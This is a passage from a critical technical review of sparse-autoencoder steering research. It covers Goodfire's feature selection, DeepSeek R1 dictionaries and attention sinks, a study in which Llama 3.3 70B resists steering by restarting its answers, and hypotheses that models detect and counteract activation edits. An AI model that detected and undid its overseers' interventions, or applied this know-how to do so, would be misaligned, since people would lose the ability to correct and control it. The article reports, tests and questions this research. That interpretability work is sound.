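Goodfire's *Decision Trees with Features* describes an earlier version of the experiment and shows how the company chose the features. This version used Llama 3 8B and 300 sentences, half of them good news for investors and half bad. It left out neutral sentences, which makes the task easier. Contrastive search produced 85 candidate features. Goodfire then trained a decision tree on each feature alone, each pair and each triple, fitting each tree to half of the sentences and scoring it on the other half.

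| Features per tree | Trees tried | Balanced accuracy of the selected tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 58% |
| 2 | 3,570 | 70% |
| 3 | 98,770 | 69% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on good news and bad news. The selected tree in each row is the one with the best F1 score on the test half. With 98,770 trees and 150 test sentences, some trees will score well by luck. If all the trees had guessed independently at random, we would expect the best to get about 68% right. The real trees share features, so luck probably helped them less than that, but the reported scores are still likely to be too high. Goodfire had also used two-thirds of the sentences to find the 85 candidate features, so the test half wasn't entirely new data.

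The Ember announcement refers readers to Goodfire's decision-tree notebook for details. If the later run selected its tree the same way, the 75% figure has the same problem. A fair test would choose the three features first, then score them once on new sentences.

### Why similar features respond differently

Goodfire suspected that some features steer poorly because the model spreads a concept over several layers. Suppose layers 15 to 23 each write part of a concept into the residual stream. Steering with a dictionary at layer 19 can change the part already there, but the later layers still add theirs, so the edit may miss most of the concept.

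*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers another explanation. Some features mainly detect patterns in the text the model has read, while others push the model towards particular words. Labels usually come from the text that activates a feature, so two features can have the same label even if only one affects the output. Arad and colleagues gave features in two of Google's Gemma models an input score and an output score. Features with high output scores steered more effectively and left the text more coherent. Features that detect patterns were more common in early layers, and features that affect the output were more common in later ones.

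Goodfire found that raising one feature was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often required setting several features to negative values. This is partly because of the "echo" features described earlier.

Echoes can't be the whole explanation, though. If two copies each had an activation of ½ and wrote in exactly the same direction, setting one to −½ would cancel the other. Either their directions differ too much for this to work, or later layers rebuild what the edit removed, which researchers call self-repair. Goodfire suggested self-repair, which could also explain why raising a feature is easier than lowering it, since later layers may amplify an added signal.

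### How well do sparse autoencoders steer in general?

Other researchers have tested steering more broadly. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results on Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries from Llama Scope, a public collection that He and colleagues released in 2024. The collection has one dictionary of about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

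Raising a coffee feature at layer 18 made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Lowering the feature removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. The feature also activated on German and Japanese passages about coffee.

Other features were less predictable. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" turned out to respond to the letters "coff", and lowering it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". Slightly raising a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. Steering worked best in the middle layers, caused chaotic output in early ones and had little effect in late ones. The coffee feature worked at a strength of 2, while a feature for hypothetical statements one layer later needed 15. These strengths are on a different scale from Ember's.

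The labels were a poor guide to which feature to use. Layer 18 had five coffee-related features. Ronge and colleagues made a list of ten terms to fit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded to each list. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly on only two of the five lists. One feature in another layer had a label about climate change but was active on more than 96% of tokens.

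Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources to make them representative. Their results show that steering can fail in these ways, but not how often. They also point out that an earlier Anthropic study didn't measure whether its steering had worked. That study found that steering with 29 features at moderate strengths had little effect on a test of general knowledge, but some features may have looked harmless because they did very little.

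In *Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre steered Llama 3.1 8B with another set of dictionaries. There too, only a narrow range of steering strengths was useful, and prompting still worked better.

The most favourable evidence comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?* They used AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders had earlier done worse than simple baselines. The model has to follow an unrelated instruction while working in a given concept, and GPT-4o rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency ($f$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for including the concept ($c$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

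$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{f} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{c}}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma 2 9B with an alcohol feature and asked for "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. That answer was rated 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. When they raised a China feature and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing. That answer scored zero because it did not follow the instruction.

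Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that badly chosen features had caused the earlier failures. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics, and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. They dropped features with little direct effect on the output and tags with too few posts, then kept the 50 best matches. For each match, they tried 20 steering strengths, from 100 to 575, on 20 instructions, and used cross-validation to choose the strength on different instructions from those used to score it. The earlier benchmark had used one setting for all features.

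Features chosen this way did much better than in the earlier study. For several forums they scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting still scored higher. Part of the gain probably came from using simple concepts like "baseball", since prompting improved as well. But the features also nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their labels from Neuronpedia, the results were about as poor as in the original benchmark.

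Differences in method and in the concepts tested may partly explain why the two papers reached different conclusions. Ronge and colleagues mostly picked features by label, as Ember's feature search did, and found that the labels were often misleading. Jørgensen and Hansen tested their features against tagged text and tuned the strength of each one, but this gave them only a small selection from dictionaries of about 131,000 features. Most of their concepts were topics, which may be easier to steer than behaviours like refusal. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

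The choice of dictionary may matter as much as the choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried their method on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, the collection Ronge and colleagues had used, and could not steer the model well. Some of the fragility found in the January stress test may be specific to those dictionaries. Neither paper tested Goodfire's dictionaries, which were trained on different data, and the one for the 70B model was also built for a larger model.

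## What did the DeepSeek R1 dictionaries show about a reasoning model?

In Goodfire's experience with Llama, steering normally worked from the first token of an answer, and raising a feature too far made the model obsessive and then incoherent. With R1, however, Goodfire reported that steering failed until the model had written a stock opening phrase, and that too much steering sometimes brought back the original behaviour. Goodfire gave one example of each effect and suggested an explanation, but it gave no success rates and said it had not yet studied either effect systematically.

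### Two dictionaries for a very large model

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. About 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active on any one token, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). The experts all write to the same residual stream, which holds 7,168 numbers per token, so a sparse autoencoder can read it as it reads Llama's. Both R1 dictionaries read it at layer 37 of 61, about the same relative depth as the Llama dictionaries.

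The configuration file that Goodfire published with the maths dictionary gives an expansion factor of 4 and a $k$ of 128. The expansion factor sets the width:

$$4 \times 7{,}168 = 28{,}672 \text{ features}$$

The other setting, $k$, fixes the L0 at 128, whether the design is TopK or BatchTopK. The average feature is therefore active on about one token in 224, compared with one in 540 for the 70B Llama dictionary. R1 has nearly ten times as many parameters as that Llama model, but its maths dictionary has less than half as many features as the Llama dictionary and so probably makes coarser distinctions. The general dictionary may well be the same width, since the highest feature number Goodfire lists from it is 24,186.

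Goodfire trained the general dictionary on its own collection of reasoning problems, which has about 27,300 rows on Hugging Face. That may not be much data for a model of this size. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes later work on Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. It estimates that training a dictionary for such a model takes billions of tokens, while tens of millions are enough for smaller models. The 27,300 rows would have to average about 37,000 tokens each to reach one billion. Unless Goodfire used more text than it published, the general dictionary probably missed many of R1's rarer features.

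The maths dictionary had more training data. It was trained on OpenR1-Math, which contains about 220,000 maths problems with solutions that R1 wrote. The dataset comes from Hugging Face's *Open R1*, a project to reconstruct the training pipeline and data that DeepSeek had not released.

Anyone who works with the general dictionary needs the corrected upload of April 2025. Goodfire doesn't explain what was wrong with the first one.

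### Does the claim to be first hold up?

Goodfire's claim to have released the first public dictionaries for a "true reasoning model" depends on the word "true", because other groups had already published dictionaries for small distilled R1 models. For example, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published *sae-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k* for the smallest of the distilled models. EleutherAI last updated that release on 26 January 2025, six days after DeepSeek released R1, according to the group's list of releases, *Sparse Autoencoders*.

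The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made another set of dictionaries, Llama Scope R1, for the distilled model with 8 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* dates the set to February. One dictionary in the set, listed on Neuronpedia as *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K*, has 32,768 features, slightly more than Goodfire's maths dictionary. Its file name suggests that the team trained it on 400 million tokens of general text and 400 million from OpenR1-Math, which Goodfire also used.

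One reason to leave out the distilled models is that they might reproduce the wording of R1's reasoning without working the same way inside. DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, whereas the distilled models learned by imitating R1's text.

R1's distilled models also write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they match or beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several maths and coding benchmarks, so they are reasoning models by the usual definition. Researchers often study them in place of R1, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* does. Goodfire's dictionaries seem to be the first public ones for the full R1, which is a narrower claim than being the first for any reasoning model. They also appear to be the first at this scale.

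### What does a backtracking feature detect?

Goodfire picked out five features from the general dictionary and published an interactive map of the rest, like the one for Llama. Goodfire's main example of a behaviour "core to reasoning models" was backtracking, in which R1 abandons one approach and tries another.

A backtracking feature could respond to a change of approach, or just to words like "wait" that often come with it. The texts that activate the feature most strongly can't show which if they contain both. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) investigated the same problem in several model families by inserting tokens associated with supposed reasoning features into other text. They found that the features were highly sensitive to such changes. A simple check of Goodfire's feature would be to add "wait" to a recipe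 and remove it from a passage where R1 changes its approach.

### Steering after "Okay"

When Goodfire steers a model by increasing a feature's activation, it usually starts at the first token of the response. This failed with R1, whose response begins with its chain of thought. Goodfire had to wait until R1 had written something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…" before steering. Goodfire didn't say whether the failed attempts left R1's answers unchanged or made them worse.

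Goodfire's example uses the prompt "What is 1024 times 2?" and feature 22,286, labeled "Division". The aim was to make R1 divide instead of multiply, so it would presumably work out 512 rather than 2,048. Goodfire listed feature strengths from 0 to 10 and marked the ones that worked.

It isn't clear which part of R1's work the edit changed. The opening ends just before R1 restates the question, so the feature may have made R1 write "1024 divided by 2" and then solve that problem correctly. A researcher could test this by writing the correct restatement for R1 and starting to steer after it. If R1 still divided, the feature would affect the arithmetic as well as the reading of the question.

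More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in R1's training that R1 treats them as part of the prompt. Goodfire also saw that the active features differed greatly among the prompt (including the opening), the rest of the chain of thought, and the final answer.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only one word and a comma. R1 had to write a longer phrase before steering worked, and Goodfire didn't report how common that phrase is.

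*Mid-Think* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the opening is special. It says that reasoning models from DeepSeek and Alibaba commonly start with "Okay" or "Alright", and it finds such openings throughout OpenR1-Math. It concludes from the models' attention patterns that "Okay" largely triggers their reasoning mode. But a word can trigger reasoning without the model treating it as part of the prompt.

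### Attention sinks near the end of the opening

Goodfire's other evidence was the position of R1's attention sinks. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. It assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. An attention sink is a token that receives a very large share of this weight even though it carries little meaning. It is usually the first token in the text.

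Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, measure this with a sink score. If a text has $T$ tokens, numbered from 0, the score for token $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{T-j}\sum_{t=j}^{T-1} a_{tj}$$

where $a_{tj}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$. Suppose five tokens give token 0 weights of 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. (The first weight is 1 because token 0 has nothing but itself to attend to.) The sink score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Wong and colleagues then average the scores over the layer's attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights.

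Sinks seem to arise because the attention weights have to add up to 1, so a token must put its attention somewhere even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested this by training models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, and no sinks emerged.

Goodfire instead called tokens sinks if their average activation strength was far higher than normal. Strong activations and high attention often occur together. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama 2 7B, the length of the first token's vector and the attention it receives jump at the same layer, around layer 2. So Goodfire probably did find attention sinks, but it didn't report the attention weights.

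Goodfire normally sees attention sinks at the beginning of a response. In R1 they appeared towards the end of the "Okay" opening, which suggested to Goodfire that R1 doesn't represent its response as having started until then. Training could plausibly have moved the sinks, since *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that a sink's position depends heavily on the training data and the loss function, and can shift away from the first token.

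However, sinks can appear in the middle of a text for other reasons. Wong and colleagues fed reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model to models from 11 families. In some of them, apparently ordinary tokens turned into "secondary" sinks partway through the layers. These tokens could be anywhere in the text and tended to carry little meaning, such as line breaks and single digits. The table compares two distilled R1 models with the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek built them from, all tested on the same 30 traces:

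| Model | Training | Secondary sinks found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original base model | 87 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled from R1 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original base model | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled from R1 | 0 |

Learning to reason like R1 made little difference for these pairs, but other kinds of training can matter a lot. The same traces produced 7 secondary sinks in Qwen2-7B and 68,709 in Qwen2-Math-7B, a version with extensive further training on mathematics. Wong and colleagues think secondary sinks support reasoning.

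They did not test the full R1. Even so, an attention sink in the middle of R1's text isn't enough to show that R1 treats that point as a boundary. A new sink can also coexist with the usual one. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that three distilled R1 models still direct noticeable attention to the beginning-of-text token. Goodfire could strengthen its case by counting sinks across whole traces and checking whether they cluster at the end of the opening.

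The sinks could also explain the steering failure more directly. If later tokens rely on them, steering during the opening might disrupt the sinks and damage the rest of the response. Wong and colleagues could often stop a secondary sink from forming by replacing the token's activations with average ones at an earlier layer. One could test this explanation in R1 by steering from the first token but leaving the sink tokens alone. If steering then worked, one could explain Goodfire's result without assuming that R1 treats the opening as part of the prompt.

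### Is it the words or the wait?

A simpler possibility is that steering R1 works only after a certain number of tokens, whatever they are. A researcher could test this by writing R1's opening, using the familiar phrase in some runs and an unusual one of the same length in others, and steering immediately afterwards. If steering worked equally well after both openings, the wording would not matter. Goodfire could also have looked at the English traces that don't begin with "Okay,", which make up less than 5% of the total.

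The experiment would also need unsteered runs with each opening, since an opening may affect the reasoning on its own. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) makes three distilled R1 models start with a chosen word, then lets them continue freely, on 500 questions from each of two maths datasets. When no first word is imposed, the models' reasoning is longer after "Okay" and "Alright" than after "First" and "To".

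The unusual opening should still make sense. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested different openings on maths problems with Olmo-3-7B, a model without reasoning training. The model got 77.3% right with an opening chosen to encourage reasoning and 76.6% with just a paragraph break, but between 33% and 47% when a random token followed the break. If steering failed after a random opening in R1, the opening itself might be the cause.

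These experiments would show whether the familiar words matter, but not whether training on them caused the delay. To test that, one could fine-tune two copies of a small reasoning model on the same solutions, using the same opening for every solution in the first copy's training data and varied openings in the second's. Goodfire's hypothesis implies that only the first copy would need the delay. A similar test on an ordinary chat model would show whether the effect has to do with reasoning or whether any sufficiently common opening can produce it.

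### When more steering brings back the original behaviour

Goodfire's second finding was that increasing the steering strength of some R1 features can temporarily return the model to its original behaviour. In an ordinary model, strengthening a dog feature makes the output more and more about dogs until it stops making sense. With these R1 features, the model first showed the intended behaviour, then went back to its original behaviour, and became incoherent only at still higher strengths.

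The example uses feature 15,072, labelled "Answer Quickly", to try to make R1 spend less time thinking about the prompt "What is the meaning of life?". Goodfire listed strengths from 1 to 10, which are evidently not on Ember's scale, as that typically ran from −1 to 1. If R1 went back to its original behaviour, it would think for its usual length of time again.

Goodfire's "working hypothesis" is that R1 implicitly recognises when an edit has disturbed its activations too much, then stops and corrects course. Goodfire suggested that training on reasoning might encourage this awareness, since reasoning models often backtrack when an approach isn't working. The example doesn't test this, because it shows at most that the original behaviour returned at some strengths, which could happen without R1 detecting anything.

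The reversal would be unusual compared with results from other models. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) added a concept's direction to the residual stream of eleven language models at many strengths. For each strength, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts, and a judge model decided whether the concept was present. As the strength increased, the concept's presence mostly rose along an S-shaped curve, with some exceptions, such as when steering made punctuation the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

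They also proved what happens at extreme strengths. Before a transformer computes its output, it rescales the final vector to a standard size. With their symbols slightly simplified, the steered logits are

$$y(\alpha) = \mathrm{LN}(x + \alpha v + R)\,W^\top$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $v$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ is the strength, $R$ is the indirect effect of steering on later layers, LN is the rescaling and $W$ converts the result to logits. Because $R$ is bounded, $\alpha v$ outweighs $x$ and $R$ when $\alpha$ is large enough.

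For a small example, we can ignore $R$ and rescale by dividing the vector by its length. If the original activation is $x = (3, 4)$ and the steering vector is $v = (1, 0)$, the rescaled vector is (0.6, 0.8) without steering, about (0.96, 0.29) at a strength of 10, and almost exactly (1, 0) at 100, where $x$ hardly affects the result. If R1 follows the same pattern, its original behaviour can return only at intermediate strengths, because a sensible answer depends on the prompt, and the prompt has little effect on the steered activation at very high strengths.

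The same paper offers a possible explanation that doesn't involve awareness. As steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls as other tokens overtake them. "Answer Quickly" might work mainly by making R1 more likely to write the marker that ends its chain of thought, and the probability of that marker could rise and fall in the same way.

Suppose R1 has only three possible next tokens. One continues its usual reasoning and has a logit of 4 at every strength. The end marker has a logit of $\alpha$, and another token has a logit of $2\alpha - 6$. These numbers are invented:

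| Strength | Usual next token | End of thinking | Other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | less than 0.01% |
| 5 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 2% | 98% |

At a strength of 5, R1 would probably stop thinking early. At 10, it would almost certainly write the other token, and if that token were another ordinary way to continue reasoning, R1 would appear to be back to normal. This may not be what happened, but a researcher could check by recording the probability of the end marker at each strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found their directions by comparing average activations on two sets of text and left sparse autoencoders to future work, so their results are only a rough guide to R1.

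Chance could also produce a reversal. R1 can give different answers to the same prompt, so if a given steering strength worked 70% of the time, 30% of attempts would fail. A failure at a higher strength might then look like a return to the original behaviour. Ruling this out would require testing many prompts repeatedly at each strength and separately scoring the intended behaviour, similarity to the unsteered answer, and coherence.

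Goodfire could test whether reasoning training causes the effect by comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that DeepSeek built from the same base model. The comparison would need directions that work in both models. If V3 reverted as often as R1, reasoning training would probably not be the cause.

To test for the awareness itself, researchers could find features that become active just as the original behaviour returns, suppress them, and see whether the steered behaviour comes back. They would also need to suppress other features of similar strength for comparison, since any large edit might change the result. McKenzie and colleagues later studied a related kind of self-correction in Llama.

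Goodfire pointed out that if reasoning models generally correct for steering, suppressing something like dishonesty may take more sophisticated methods. The "Answer Quickly" example is far from enough to show that, because it covers only one prompt and concerns the length of a chain of thought.

Goodfire had a chance to look for both effects in Kimi K2 Thinking, another large reasoning model. The company says it collected activations for 3 billion tokens, trained a dictionary on them, and turned features up and down while the model was still reasoning. In its account of the work, Goodfire doesn't give success rates or say whether steering had to wait for an opening phrase or whether strong steering ever restored the original behaviour.

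## Do language models resist steering?

Goodfire's suggestion that R1 corrects for steering rested on a single prompt. McKenzie and colleagues looked for self-correction in thousands of responses from five other models, using Goodfire's dictionaries for the two Llama models. They steered each model towards a topic unrelated to the user's question. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and went back to the question while the steering was still on. The researchers, most of them at the company AE Studio, call this "endogenous steering resistance". The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted their paper in 2026.

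In one example, researchers asked Llama how to calculate probability while raising a feature for lists of body positions. Llama said to stand with your feet together, lean forward and count the "zaps" you feel. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised and explained how to count possible outcomes. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

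### Steering towards the wrong topic

The study used 38 prompts about everyday tasks, such as adding fractions or folding a fitted sheet. Without steering, the five models averaged between 88 and 92 out of 100. For each trial, the researchers picked a random feature from a filtered dictionary. They left out the 100 features most active in the model's normal answer, since these might be relevant to the prompt. If the dictionary had labels, they also left out the more abstract half of the features, because it is hard to tell whether an answer has drifted towards something like "diplomatic refusal".

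They then raised the feature at every token the model generated. For each feature, they searched for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Most of these attempts were either on topic or completely derailed. If the on-topic attempts scored 90 and the derailed ones 0, an average of 30 would mean that a third of the attempts never needed correcting.

The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split an answer into separate attempts only where the model explicitly wrote that it was starting again. The study counted a response with more than one attempt as a restart, and counted a restart as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first, even if the last attempt was still poor.

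### How often did the models recover?

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and recovered in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts helped. The other models, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and recovered in less than 1%. The judge found no restarts in 7,892 responses generated without steering, which is strong evidence that steering caused the restarts, directly or indirectly. Four other judge models regraded a sample of 1,000 responses, and all ranked Llama 3.3 70B first.

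The 70B model differs from the others in how it was steered as well as in size. McKenzie and colleagues steered it at layer 33 of 80 with directions from layer 50, because they had seen that this gave better answers and clearer recoveries. They acknowledge that choosing the layer this way could bias the results, though they chose it before the main experiments on removing features.

They attribute the difference to the extra layers that earlier steering leaves to correct the disturbance. If they are right, the comparison between models favours the 70B one, which had 47 layers left after the edit. Llama 3.1 8B, steered at layer 19 of 32, had 13, and the Gemma models had at most 24. Steering the 8B model at layer 13, the same relative depth as in the 70B model, would make the comparison fairer.

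The mismatch also makes it unclear what the features do at layer 33, since a direction learned at layer 50 may mean something else 17 layers earlier. The researchers checked this with directions that didn't come from any dictionary. They ran 200 random Wikipedia titles through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded the activations at the steering layer and subtracted the average. Steering with 62 of these directions led to recoveries in 3.6% of 278 responses, which is only about ten responses (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 6.5%). Still, recoveries don't require Goodfire's features or a direction borrowed from another layer.

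The researchers also tried ten steering strengths and found that recoveries were most common slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the model repeat itself. The restart rate peaked at 2.7%, or about six of the 226 responses at that strength, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The peak rate was lower than the main result of 7.4% because this test used the same strength for every feature, which was too strong for some and too weak for others.

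All these figures leave out silent corrections, where a model drifts back to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure them with a second judge prompt, then had a person rate 40 of the same responses without seeing the judge's scores. The person gave an average of 3.3 to responses that the judge had scored at least 8 out of 10 for recovery, so the researchers didn't use the new judge for their results. The smaller models may recover more often than the published rates suggest.

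Restarts are easy to encourage. Adding an instruction to stop and "get back on track" after going off topic raised the 70B model's restarts to 31.7% and its recoveries to 14.8%. About half of the restarts helped, as before. McKenzie and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic examples of self-correction, which raised its recovery rate from 0.4% to 18.3%, according to their project page. In the paper, they attribute the gain entirely to more frequent restarts, since the share of restarts that helped stayed flat however many of these examples the training data contained.

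### Removing 26 features

If part of the model checks whether an answer fits the question, disabling that part should reduce restarts. McKenzie and colleagues looked for such a part with Ember's contrastive search. They took one normal answer from Llama 3.3 70B to each of the 38 prompts, then shuffled the answers so that each followed the wrong question. The search returned 26 features that seemed to separate the correct pairs from the mismatched ones. The researchers then repeated the steering experiment with these features held at zero.

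They also ran two controls. In one, they removed random features that were normally active about as often and as strongly as the 26. In the other, they used 20 new prompts from subjects such as biology and history, in case the 26 features mattered only for the prompts used to find them.

| Prompts | Features removed | Responses | Restarts | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 38 | None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
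| Original 38 | All 26 | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original 38 | 26 random ones (three sets) | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| New 20 | None | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| New 20 | The 18 more active on mismatched pairs | 239 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| New 20 | The 8 more active on correct pairs | 240 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| New 20 | All 26 | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |

On the original prompts, removing the 26 features cut restarts by a quarter and barely changed the quality of first attempts. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since there were nearly 5,000 responses in each condition, and removing the random features had no such effect. At least some of the 26 features therefore probably contribute to restarts, although most restarts still happened without them.

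The results on new prompts are much weaker. McKenzie and colleagues write that removing features reduced recoveries by 30–45%, but their figures for removing all 26 give a reduction of 24%, from twelve recoveries to nine. Removing either subset alone seems to have reduced recoveries more than removing both, which would be odd if real, but the differences are again only one or two responses.

It is also hard to say what the 26 features represent. The one that responded most distinctively to mismatched answers is labelled "Technical term definition transitions", and the next one's label is about formal acknowledgments. Features with more promising labels, such as one about realising mistakes, showed no clear difference. Since McKenzie and colleagues consider the labels unreliable, the 26 features could be monitoring features with bad labels, or features that affect restarts indirectly.

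The researchers now describe this more cautiously. In the February 2026 preprint, they called the features "off-topic detectors" and wrote of "dedicated" circuits for checking consistency. In the conference version, they call the features "self-correction-associated" and don't claim to have found a clean monitoring circuit, though the project page still says "we found circuits".

Across 146 recoveries, the features were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part as in answers that never went wrong, and 2.1 times as active after the correction. These results are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the search had looked for features that distinguish mismatched answers from correct ones. Many such features would probably be more active on off-topic text whether or not they help cause a restart.

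### Does the off-topic text explain the restarts?

Llama has usually written several sentences of nonsense before it restarts, and those sentences are part of its input for predicting the next token. It might therefore restart because of the nonsense in its input, without detecting anything unusual in its activations.

To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic responses that Llama 3.3 70B had written under steering. They inserted each one as the start of an answer in a new conversation, a technique called prefilling, and let the model continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the inserted text, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. When the researchers steered the model throughout on the same questions, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts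 improved the answer.

The comparison is rough because the researchers had to choose responses that stayed off topic long enough, which excluded prompts where the model corrected itself early. But the main result doesn't depend on this comparison. Off-topic text can cause restarts without steering, and steering seems to make them less successful. In a summary for the conference, McKenzie and colleagues write that the restart is "often triggered by the model reading its own off-topic text".

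*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models can tell better than chance when someone has inserted or edited text on their side of a conversation, and that they sometimes disown it. Some of Llama's restarts might therefore be reactions to the prefilling itself. A useful reverse experiment would keep steering the model but give it a clean, on-topic start, and count how often it restarts before it has written anything wrong. Restarts at that point would be evidence of an internal signal.

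A second experiment looked at what happens after a restart. The steering is still on, so one might expect the model to go off topic again, but it often doesn't. Perhaps the on-topic sentences it has just written keep it on course. For 447 cases of self-correction, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text, which a judge scored for relevance:

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
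| Written with no earlier text to build on | 8.7 |
| Written after a clean, on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

They matched the length of the clean passage to that of the model's own text after the restart. The share of the improvement that on-topic context can explain is then

$$\frac{30.4 - 8.7}{54.5 - 8.7} \approx 0.47$$

or about half. McKenzie and colleagues can't yet say what explains the rest. The model's own correction may be more useful context than a generic passage, for instance because an apology for writing about body positions makes it clear what to avoid. Restarting may also set off some internal process that counteracts the steering.

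Selection could also explain part of the gap. If the researchers chose the 447 cases because the answer had improved, the text after the restart was bound to score fairly well, whereas they did not select the continuations of the clean passages this way. They could remove this advantage by having the steered model write a new continuation after each restart and scoring that.

### Is R1's reversal the same effect?

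Llama 3.3 70B is not a reasoning model, yet it sometimes recovers from steering. That weakens Goodfire's suggestion that reasoning training is what leads a model to correct for a disturbance. One researcher, Murat Cubuktepe, worked on both studies, but the effects they describe differ in several ways.

Llama goes off topic and then corrects itself within a single answer, most often at strengths slightly below the calibrated level. Goodfire saw R1's reversal by comparing separate answers, at strengths above those that worked, and doesn't mention R1 announcing a correction. The features also differ. A feature for body positions puts off-topic text into an answer about probability, but "Answer Quickly" doesn't conflict with a question about the meaning of life, so R1 would have had no such text to react to.

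Llama might still show a reversal like R1's that the restart counts can't reveal. The test at ten strengths went well above the calibrated level, so the first-attempt scores should already show whether it does. If they fell as steering increased, then rose again before the output broke down, that would match the reversal Goodfire described in R1.

Goodfire's hypothesis also depends on R1 recognising the disturbance. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) tested whether models can report being steered. Without special training, Llama 3 70B reported steering in 1.7% of steered trials, and QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, in 5.8%. After training, the rates rose to 87% and 95%.

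Being able to detect steering didn't help the models withstand it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried to steer five of the trained models, not including those two, towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often than their untrained versions, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This is partly because strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, which counted as a failure to steer them. The result shows that recognising steering and correcting for it are separate abilities, but it doesn't rule out Goodfire's hypothesis, because a model might react to a disturbance that it can't report.

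Goodfire researchers have since proposed an explanation that doesn't require recognition. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model's layers passively pull disturbed activations back towards the regions where activations from ordinary text lie, which they call basins. To find these basins, they changed an activation in small steps and measured how much the output of the next few layers moved. The output moved little inside a basin and a lot on the border between two basins.

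On this account, steering pushes an activation from one basin into another, and it can fail by pushing too far or not far enough. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. The best fixed strength made a Chinese token the most likely next one for 74.8% of tokens in a sample of web text. Adjusting the strength at each token to land in the Chinese basin raised this to 77.9%. The gain is modest, but the researchers had predicted it from the positions of the basins.

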